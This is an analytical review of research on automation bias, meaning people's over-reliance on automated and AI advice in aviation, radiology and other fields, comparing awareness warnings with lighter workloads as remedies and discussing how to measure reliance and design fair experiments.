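# Reducing Automation Bias: Warnings and Training Compared with More Time and Lighter Workloads

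## What automation bias is and the two proposed remedies

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when a system gives no alert, instead of checking the available evidence. Psychologists began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and later researchers looked for it in hospitals, courts and the military. It is hard to deal with because the systems are usually right. People who use them tend to do better overall, but they also make mistakes they would not have made alone. Most proposals for reducing it either make people aware of the danger or give them more time and fewer competing demands so that they can check.

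*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images, which helps doctors decide on a patient's next steps. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

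The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The 11 with moderate experience scored 81.3% and 24.8%. The five very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the field according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

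The 80% includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave. The researchers did not measure how well radiologists do unaided, a limitation Diagnostic Imaging noted. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez seems right to conclude that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment cannot tell us how large the effect is in routine screening.

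### Terms

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe an early example from a flight simulator. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, even though their other instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. They also cite the Patriot missile system, which fired on a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War and killed three aircrew. The operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

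An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many errors in the test set.

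Writers often conflate automation bias with complacency, a related idea that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define as insufficient monitoring of an automated system's output. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a typical case, in which a clinician near the end of a shift is handling several tasks and using a system that has been reliable so far. Complacency shows most readily in omission errors. Commission errors are the clearer sign of automation bias, because the person has received specific advice and acted on it.

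Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital mix-up between Dilantin, a seizure drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the order system. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen did not match a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the screen. Getting people to look at contrary evidence is therefore not always enough to prevent over-reliance.

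Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. It may have occurred in a trial that Sánchez reviews, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 working alone. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and some may have worded their questions to the model badly. The trial did not test either explanation.

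Jovchevski and colleagues hold that accepting wrong advice is automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against it. On their view, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction with no sign of a problem has just been unlucky. They suggest that errors made under an unreasonable workload may also fall outside the concept, since the operator could not in practice have checked. This definition makes sense for assigning blame but is a poor one for comparing remedies, because it would leave out the errors that a lighter workload is supposed to prevent.

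### Origins in cockpit research

The concept of automation bias comes from work that Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began in the 1990s with support from NASA. Airlines were automating tasks such as navigation and fault detection to reduce human error, and the two psychologists suspected that the aids were creating a new kind of error. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in highly automated cockpits, gives the definition that most later authors quote. It defines automation bias as the omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

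People might miss things with or without a machine. Skitka describes an experiment that tested this in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on part of this work. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka's team had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

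Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. Yet they gave more correct responses over the whole session, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. Removing the aid would have eliminated the errors it introduced but lowered the total score, so researchers look for ways to keep the advice and improve how people check it.

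### How large the effect is

Goddard and colleagues wrote the standard review of this literature. It appeared online in 2011, though later authors usually date it to 2012. They screened 13,821 papers and kept 74. They found that most of the research shows better overall performance when people have decision support. They also concluded, in a passage that *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes, that automation bias seems fairly robust and is not limited to any one field.

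The most commonly cited finding from this work is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The calculation was already in Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (April 2012), but later sources don't always credit it. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), for example, credits a 2014 Goddard paper. The thesis pooled four healthcare studies that compared people who had erroneous computer output with people who had none. Those with the erroneous output made errors on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), while those without it made the same errors on 172 of 407 (42%). Weighting the studies gave a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

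The 26% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 12 extra wrong decisions per hundred. The comparison group matters because people made 42 wrong decisions per hundred even without computer advice. An experiment without such a group, like the mammography study, cannot separate the errors caused by bad advice from those people would have made anyway.

The widely cited estimate also rests on limited evidence. Goddard called the analysis small and indicative, and it included only four studies, too few to check for publication bias. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms, the earliest from 1995. The fourth is less relevant because nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders, rather than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. None of the four involved anything like a present-day AI system.

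Goddard regards a different measure, the negative consultation, as the clearest sign of the bias. This is when a person gives a correct answer, then sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Four studies recorded these switches in 6% to 11% of cases. They have to be weighed against switches from wrong answers to right ones. In the study with the 6% figure, physicians moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 12% of cases, a net gain of six percentage points.

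### The two remedies

Awareness interventions change what people know. They include warnings, information about a system's errors, and courses on automation bias. They are based on the assumption that people would check the system's advice if they understood the risk of not doing so.

Environment redesign changes the time limit, the number of parallel tasks, the caseload or the order of work. It assumes that people already know enough but fail to check because they lack time or attention. Reviews give this some support. Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time constraint among the influences on automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, conclude that the bias appears to be associated with cognitive load, the demand that a task places on working memory and attention, and suggest that remedies might focus on reducing that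 load. They also found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. These people have no parallel task to remove, but a longer time limit might help them.

The two assumptions lead to different predictions. If ignorance is the obstacle, people who learn how a system fails should check more and make fewer errors with the same deadline and caseload. Extra time alone should achieve little, because people who don't doubt the advice have no reason to spend the time checking it. If time and attention are the obstacle, people with a longer deadline or one fewer task should catch more wrong advice without learning anything new. A warning should then do little for a doctor who has a few seconds per case. An experimenter can test these predictions by giving one group a warning, a second more time, a third both and a fourth neither. People may need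 both, in which case each remedy would have little effect when tested alone.

A warning might make people distrust the system in general, so that they reject good advice along with bad. This would reduce commission errors but increase under-reliance, so a remedy has to be judged on both kinds of mistake.

Skitka's early experiment with the students raises doubts about both assumptions. The students knew that the aid could fail, and on average they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Knowing in general that the system makes mistakes was plainly not enough, although a supporter of awareness interventions could reply that nobody had told these students about their own tendency to go along with it.

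Workload alone does not explain the result either. Students without the aid had the same joystick, gauges and map to attend to, and they missed almost nothing. The aided students' tracking was no better, so they did not put the attention they saved into steering. A supporter of redesign can still argue that a heavy load makes people lean on an aid once they have one. Testing that would require varying the load, which Skitka did not do here.

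A hospital can use both remedies at once by teaching its radiologists about automation bias and cutting the number of images they read per hour, though cost and feasibility may push it towards one of them. After the mammography experiment, RSNA reported, Thomas Dratsch proposed displaying the system's confidence in each suggestion, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. None of these gives a radiologist more time. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) offers one reason for such a preference, which is that people can choose how to design an interface but time pressure is part of clinical work.

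Some remedies do not fit neatly under either heading. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as recording their own answer first. Like redesign, it changes the conditions of work, but it still depends on people thinking for themselves, and it may take up time where redesign would free it. Accountability is also hard to classify, because it affects people's motives without giving them knowledge or time. Changes to the display, such as offering information instead of a recommendation, are another kind of remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. Under that scheme, awareness interventions belong with users, caseloads with organisations, and much of what engineers can do with technical design.

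## Why people fail to check automated advice

Someone who accepts wrong advice may not have looked at the evidence against it, may have misunderstood that evidence, or may have understood it and trusted the system anyway. Many experiments record little besides the final decision, which is the same in all three cases. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that nearly every study in its area measures reliance, but many don't measure whether people doubted the advice or tried to verify it. This information matters for choosing a remedy, because a reminder to check doesn't help people who have already checked.

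### The steps of an assisted decision

Suppose an alarm sounds in a control room and a diagnostic system reports a leak in an oxygen valve. The operator must decide whether to check this diagnosis before ordering a repair. Checking means gathering evidence, such as the tank level and the flow through the valve, and working out what it indicates. The operator then weighs this evidence against the diagnosis and acts.

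If the system misses a fault, it gives no advice, and an operator who relies on the alarm makes an omission error. When the system does give advice, the operator may accept it unchecked because they think the system never fails, because they are busy with something else, or because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. An operator who checks may stop too early, for instance after one reading that fits a blocked valve as well as a leaking one.

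An operator who has all the readings may still misinterpret them. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) point to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support an existing belief. A diagnosis on the screen can create such a belief before the operator opens any readings.

The nurse in the Dilantin mix-up weighed the evidence but trusted the screen over the handwritten record. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a similar pattern in a study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder. When ice formed on the simulated aircraft, some pilots followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response as well as locating the ice.

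An operator who concludes that the advice is wrong may still accept it, perhaps because overruling the system requires a supervisor's approval. Neither a warning about the system nor a longer deadline would remove that requirement.

### Attention as a common cause

Early accounts of commission errors grouped two different failures together. Once a computer had given an answer, people either did not look for other information or discounted it. Manzey and colleagues regard only the discounting as a decision bias in the strict sense. A person who never looks is more like a complacent operator who has stopped watching a reliable machine.

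In a 2010 review that became the main theoretical account of the subject, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced complacency and at least most forms of automation bias to the same cause, a shift of attention away from the automated task and the evidence about it. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the system.

Manzey and colleagues describe how the habit of not checking could grow. Each correct piece of advice raises the person's trust, so they check a little less. Because the system is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the effort saved encourages them to keep checking less. A system failure lowers trust, and its effect is stronger than that of correct advice.

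Romeo and Conti report that researchers disagree about how closely complacency and automation bias are related, with some stressing that the two have different causes. They also distinguish limits of attention and working memory from decisional causes, such as the tendency to save mental effort. This distinction seems more important for choosing a remedy, because we can know that people withdraw their attention without knowing whether they had none to spare or preferred to use it elsewhere.

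Two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues supported the attention account. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other, 75% did. Most of these participants had not checked the diagnosis properly, which suggested that people err simply because they do not look. The 2012 experiments complicated that explanation.

### What people did before they accepted a wrong diagnosis

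For their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to find and repair faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. They then divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and the other three each used a different version of an aid that diagnosed faults. One version gave only the diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated version carried them out once the student confirmed. All the students had two side tasks: recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

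The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could see which evidence each student had opened and how long they had spent on it. Researchers cannot see this in most studies of over-reliance.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks, then got one wrong. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and had explicitly warned them to check it, but 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The rate was 43% with the least automated version, 50% with the middle version and 36% with the most automated, and the differences were not statistically significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

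Most of these errors happened even though the student had fully checked the aid's diagnosis. Of the 18 students who followed the aid when it failed, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had checked incompletely. While the aid was reliable, students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses. They checked slightly less when it took more work, falling from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the most complex.

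The time students spent on each reading may help explain what happened to the 11. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who missed it spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues inferred that many of the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

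The timing alone does not establish this inference, though it is plausible. A student who noticed a contradiction would naturally stop to study it, so noticing may have caused the extra time rather than resulted from it. A student who saw the contradiction and quickly dismissed it would also have spent no extra time.

The second experiment addressed this with 88 engineering students, who all used the most automated aid. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start, which made them less likely to err later. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

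Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower.
- One had opened them all, could report the contradictory evidence and had followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

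By comparison, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, so poor memory is unlikely to explain the errors. It is unclear whether the three students who remembered a normal flow failed to take in the number or misread it to fit the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues thought misreading was unlikely in the first experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

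Eleven errors are too few to estimate how common each failure is in general. The students had also just been trained for hours and told directly to check, so they probably checked more than people do after months with a reliable system. But students do not seem to be the only people who look at information without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight system's mode and still got the mode wrong.

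### Effort and expected benefit

People may also skip a check because they do not expect it to be worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain by it.

A simple version of the idea is that a check is worthwhile when

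p × L > c

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking. This assumes that a check always catches the error.

Suppose a doctor approves prescriptions that a computer suggests. Checking a suggestion takes one minute, and correcting a typical error takes 30 minutes. If one suggestion in 10 is wrong, skipping the check leads to an average of three minutes of corrections per suggestion, so the doctor should check. If one in 100 is wrong, the average falls to 0.3 minutes, and the doctor saves time by accepting every suggestion.

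Suppose that one error in 50 seriously harms a patient, and that the hospital would give up 200 hours of staff time to prevent that harm. The average loss from an error rises from 30 minutes to about 269. If one suggestion in 100 is wrong, skipping a check loses an average of 2.7 minutes, so the doctor should check every prescription after all.

The doctor is unlikely to learn this from experience. A serious error occurs once in 5,000 prescriptions, so a doctor who approves 1,000 without checking has about an 82% chance of never encountering one. They will probably encounter around 10 ordinary errors, which take five hours to correct, but they will have saved almost 17 hours by not checking, so everything they have seen supports the habit. Yet a hospital that handles 100,000 prescriptions this way should expect 20 patients to suffer serious harm.

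The doctor and the hospital may also put different values on L, the harm from an uncaught error. If the patient bears most of that harm and the doctor does all the checking, skipping the check can make sense for the doctor even when the doctor and the hospital both know exactly how often the system fails.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the general idea in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exits of mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. People followed wrong suggestions more often when the mazes were harder. In an experiment where all 114 participants worked on hard mazes, people followed wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent. People therefore checked more when checking took less effort and when correct answers paid more, as the inequality predicts.

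Making the check easier also helped. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's route appeared as a highlighted line on the maze than when it appeared as a written list of turns. When the line changed colour after passing through a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. But mazes are unusually favourable because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* warns that in other settings an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. A link to a source, by contrast, makes the answer easier to verify.

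Advice can lead to worse decisions even when people make this trade perfectly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a rational person who receives advice, knows how reliable it is, and then decides how much more information is worth gathering. One of their examples is a treatment that helps patients in one condition a little, helps those in another a great deal and harms those in a third. Without advice, the decision maker finds it worthwhile to run diagnostic tests. Chen and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, advice can lead the person to skip the tests even though it is less informative than they are. The final decisions are then worse on average, although the person reasons correctly and has no false beliefs about the system.

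This result depends on judging the decision as a patient would, without counting the effort the person saves. It also requires at least three possible states of the world. If there are only two, such as a patient having a disease or not, advice in the model never makes decisions worse on average. The proof shows that rational checking can produce this kind of harm, but not how often it does so in practice.

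Some evidence also suggests that people do not make the trade well. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than they should have. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were sensibly saving effort, although the conclusion depends on the penalties the researchers assigned to each way of dividing attention.

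### What the explanations imply for the two remedies

If people skip checks because they overestimate the system, and so set p too low in the inequality, accurate information should help. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its first experiment gave 359 participants reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was randomly right or wrong. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, and those with more trust in AI were especially likely to do so. The link with trust is only a correlation, however, and correcting a belief does not always encourage checking. Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was, so accurate figures would have given them a reason to check less.

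A shortage of attention calls for redesigning the work, for example by giving the operator fewer alarms or a colleague to share them with. The workload experiments test whether reducing the load leads people to catch more errors.

A weak incentive to check is harder to address with either remedy alone. Telling the doctor in the example that 99% of suggestions are correct could confirm that checking is not worth a minute. A lighter caseload would make that minute easier to spare, but the doctor might reasonably spend it on something else. The hospital would also have to give the doctor a stronger reason to care about the rare serious error, or make checking so easy that the doctor needs little reason to do it.

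Shaw and Nave tested rewards combined with feedback in an experiment with 450 participants. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant, those in this group still followed most of its wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. Because the feedback also showed people how often the assistant failed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of that information from the effect of the money.

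Extra time helps only if people use it to examine the evidence. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with no time limit followed about 75% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 72% for people who had 30 seconds per puzzle. Apparently, many people with no time limit still did not work through the puzzles themselves.

People who look at a reading without taking in what it shows have a different problem. The students in Manzey's experiments who opened every reading had done what their instructors asked and had no reason to think the check was unfinished. A longer deadline would have given them more time after they had made up their minds. Fewer side tasks might have helped them concentrate, but Manzey and colleagues did not vary the side tasks, and 13 of the 14 students without an aid found the fault while doing the same ones. A more direct approach would be to make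 people state what a reading shows before they can accept the diagnosis, so that opening the reading is not enough.

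## How to measure whether a remedy works

Researchers measure people's reliance on automation in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine whether a remedy such as a warning or a lighter workload appears to work.

### The main measures

The simplest measure is the rate of following wrong advice, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. Calculating it requires only the final decisions, but it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about whether to count these cases. Ten experiments used a definition of over-reliance that includes decisions where the person's first answer was already wrong. Another ten used one that excludes them, because the advice may have made no difference.

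Negative consultations are a stricter measure, since the person must have had the right answer before seeing the advice. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out, an experimenter cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. They therefore use two rates that cover only disagreements:

- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice.
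- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice.

Both measures would equal 1 for a perfect user. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 1 gives the rate of negative consultations among the cases where one could occur. Some researchers instead report a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the system's answer. This fraction does not separate harmful switches from helpful ones.

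For estimates on a scale, such as a percentage risk, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. A doctor who puts a patient's risk of cancer at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of AI-assisted cancer risk estimates in which general practitioners moved about 54%.

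The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A doctor who starts at 59%, sees 60% and ends at 57% scores −2. Researchers often replace such scores with 0 or 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size of the effect. The formula also doesn't measure whether the advice was right, which is a bigger problem for comparing remedies. A fall in the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 is an improvement if the advice was bad but a loss if it was good, so experimenters have to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

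Verification can be measured by what people do before they decide, such as how many readings they open and how long they spend on them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that separately recorded how much people used the underlying evidence and how much they used the AI's explanations. Those who used the evidence more said they relied on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more said they relied on it more. Reading an explanation should therefore not count as verification. Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing them, because their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

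More checking does not guarantee better decisions. Some of Manzey's students opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites a study in which people spent extra time on cases with wrong advice but were still less accurate on them than on cases with correct advice.

### How the same events give different rates

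Suppose a person has to make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and would get 800 right alone. They receive advice that is right in 900 cases, and its errors are independent of theirs. In 80 cases the person is right and the advice is wrong (10% of 800). In 180 cases the person is wrong and the advice is right (90% of 200). Both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20.

If the person switches to the advice in 30% of the 80 cases where only they were right and 60% of the 180 where only the advice was right, they lose 24 right answers and gain 108. This leaves them with 800 − 24 + 108 = 884 right decisions.

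A researcher could report the 24 harmful switches in three ways:

- 2.4% of all 1,000 decisions
- 24% of the 100 decisions with wrong advice
- 30% of the 80 decisions in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

The rate of following wrong advice is higher still, at 44%, because it also includes the 20 cases where both the person and the advice were wrong.

Published figures also use different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues report that pathology experts made harmful switches in about 7% of cases, but this is 38 switches divided by all 560 decisions with AI support, including those where the AI was right. This kind of rate falls whenever the AI improves, even if people are just as easy to mislead. If the advice in the example were wrong half as often, the 2.4% would fall to 1.2%, while the 30% would stay the same.

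### General distrust and better discrimination

Suppose a warning halves both switching rates, to 15% and 30%. Harmful switches fall from 24 to 12, but helpful switches fall from 108 to 54, so the person gets only 842 decisions right, 42 fewer than before. Counting only harmful switches would make this warning look successful. A remedy that halved only the harmful switches would raise the total to 896.

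| | No remedy | Warning that halves both rates | Remedy that halves only harmful switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Helpful switches | 108 | 54 | 108 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 100) | 44 | 32 | 32 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 900) | 72 | 126 | 72 |
| Right final decisions (out of 1,000) | 884 | 842 | 896 |

The warning has made the person distrust the system in general. They made 4.5 helpful switches for every harmful one both before and after the warning, so they have become no more selective about which advice to follow. With the other remedy the ratio rises to nine, which shows that the person has become better at telling good advice from bad. A study that recorded only the wrong advice people accepted would not show the difference between the two remedies. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 experiments reported over-reliance and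 only eight reported under-reliance.

Final accuracy alone is not enough either. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine two remedies used with a system that is right 70% of the time. Both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first makes people follow the advice more selectively, in 30% of cases instead of 50%. The second makes them follow it in 90% of cases, and every suggestion they still reject is correct. People who received the second remedy would become less accurate if the system got worse.

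*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain came from people accepting more correct advice, so it isn't evidence that explanations reduce automation bias.

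A remedy has to be judged on over-reliance, under-reliance and final accuracy together. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies a similar standard to explanations shown when a user's trust is low. It predicts that they will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance, and so increase accuracy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two sources of lost accuracy. They compare a person with an ideal decision maker who follows the advice equally often but chooses the best cases for it. The difference between their scores is the loss from poor discrimination. Any further shortfall from the best possible score comes from following the advice too often or too rarely.

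In the example, the best possible score is 980 if the evidence can settle every disagreement. The person followed the advice in 132 of the 260 disagreements. If the advice had been right in all 132, they would have scored 932. They lost 48 decisions by following the advice too rarely and another 48 by following it in the wrong cases. After the warning, the first loss more than doubles to 114, while the second falls to 24 because the person follows half as much advice and so has half as many chances to be misled. Someone can thus accept a fair amount of wrong advice and still follow the system too little overall.

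All these scores weight every mistake equally. The warning prevents 12 harmful switches but also 54 helpful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful switch does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a missed correction. That could be true if a harmful switch leads to an unnecessary operation and a missed correction leads only to a repeat test. Researchers should decide how to weight the two mistakes before they see the results.

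### A fair test of the two remedies

An experiment to compare the remedies would randomly assign professionals to four groups, with a heavy or light workload and with or without a warning. Everyone would judge the same cases with the same advice, in a task they already do at work.

Errors in the advice should be about as rare in an experiment as they are in practice. When errors are frequent, people learn to distrust the system during the experiment, and their distrust is also more often justified. If the advice in the example were right in only 600 cases, people would make 776 correct decisions at the original switching rates and 788 with the warning that halved both rates. An experiment with many errors can therefore make a warning look helpful when it would do harm in a clinic.

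When wrong advice is rare, the experiment needs many participants. Suppose each professional judges 100 cases, two of them with wrong advice, and would get 80% right alone. Each then provides an average of only 1.6 cases in which a harmful switch could occur. Researchers need about 120 such cases with the warning and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful switches from 30% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. That requires about 150 professionals, or more if some people are much easier to mislead than others.

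To measure harmful switches directly, researchers must ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. This step is itself a form of cognitive forcing and could make everyone more careful. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included it, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions do not. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* adds that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to the advice.

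A better option is to add, at each workload, a group that judges the cases without advice. In the example, people working alone would be wrong in 20 of the 100 cases where the advice is wrong, and people with the advice are wrong in 44. The difference is the same 24 extra errors, and no one has to record a first answer. Each workload needs its own group because busy people make more mistakes with or without advice.

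The heavy workload should resemble a real one, such as a full list of patients. Earlier research cited in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* found that time pressure can increase or decrease reliance, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure begins. Results obtained with an artificial deadline might therefore not apply to a busy ward. Researchers should also report how much staff time each remedy takes, since a warning takes minutes while halving a caseload requires twice the staff.

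The four groups would show whether the effect of one remedy depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose people with a heavy workload make harmful switches in 40% of the possible cases without a warning and 38% with one, and people with a light workload do so in 36% and 18%. The warning lowers the rate by two percentage points under a heavy workload and 18 under a light one. Without a warning, the lighter workload lowers the rate by only four points. In this case, warnings help much only when people have time to act on them, and the warning's average effect of 10 points is far from its effect under either workload.

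People with a light workload might already check everything, so a warning would help only those who are busy. Or each remedy might have the same effect with or without the other, and a hospital could then decide on each according to its cost.

Warnings and workload could also interact to affect how people treat correct advice. A busy doctor who receives a warning but has no time to check might reject right and wrong suggestions alike, while a doctor who receives the same warning and has more time could investigate and reject only the wrong ones. To detect this, researchers would have to measure how often people accept correct advice in all four groups.

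An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is harder to detect than a simple effect. Detecting an interaction of 15 percentage points would take about four times as many people as detecting a simple effect of that size, or roughly 600 professionals at the error rate above, whereas the mammography experiment had 27. A small experiment that finds no interaction is only weak evidence that none exists.

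### Whom the results apply to

Most researchers avoid the cost of recruiting professionals. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people, many of them paid online workers.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that experiments may exaggerate automation bias when they test people on unfamiliar tasks or tasks in which they have no stake. They found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the studies that found it recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant training, such as medical students, on tasks unlike their usual work. Three tested experts on familiar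 tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. These add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the survey contains a counting error. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work.

Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation is that online workers want to finish quickly and have little reason to examine the advice. This fits the maze experiments, where a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. But the survey compares studies that differ in other ways too. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict future events, which is harder than judging something they can verify now. Studies of experts also tend to be small, so they are more likely to miss a bias that exists. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was intended for.

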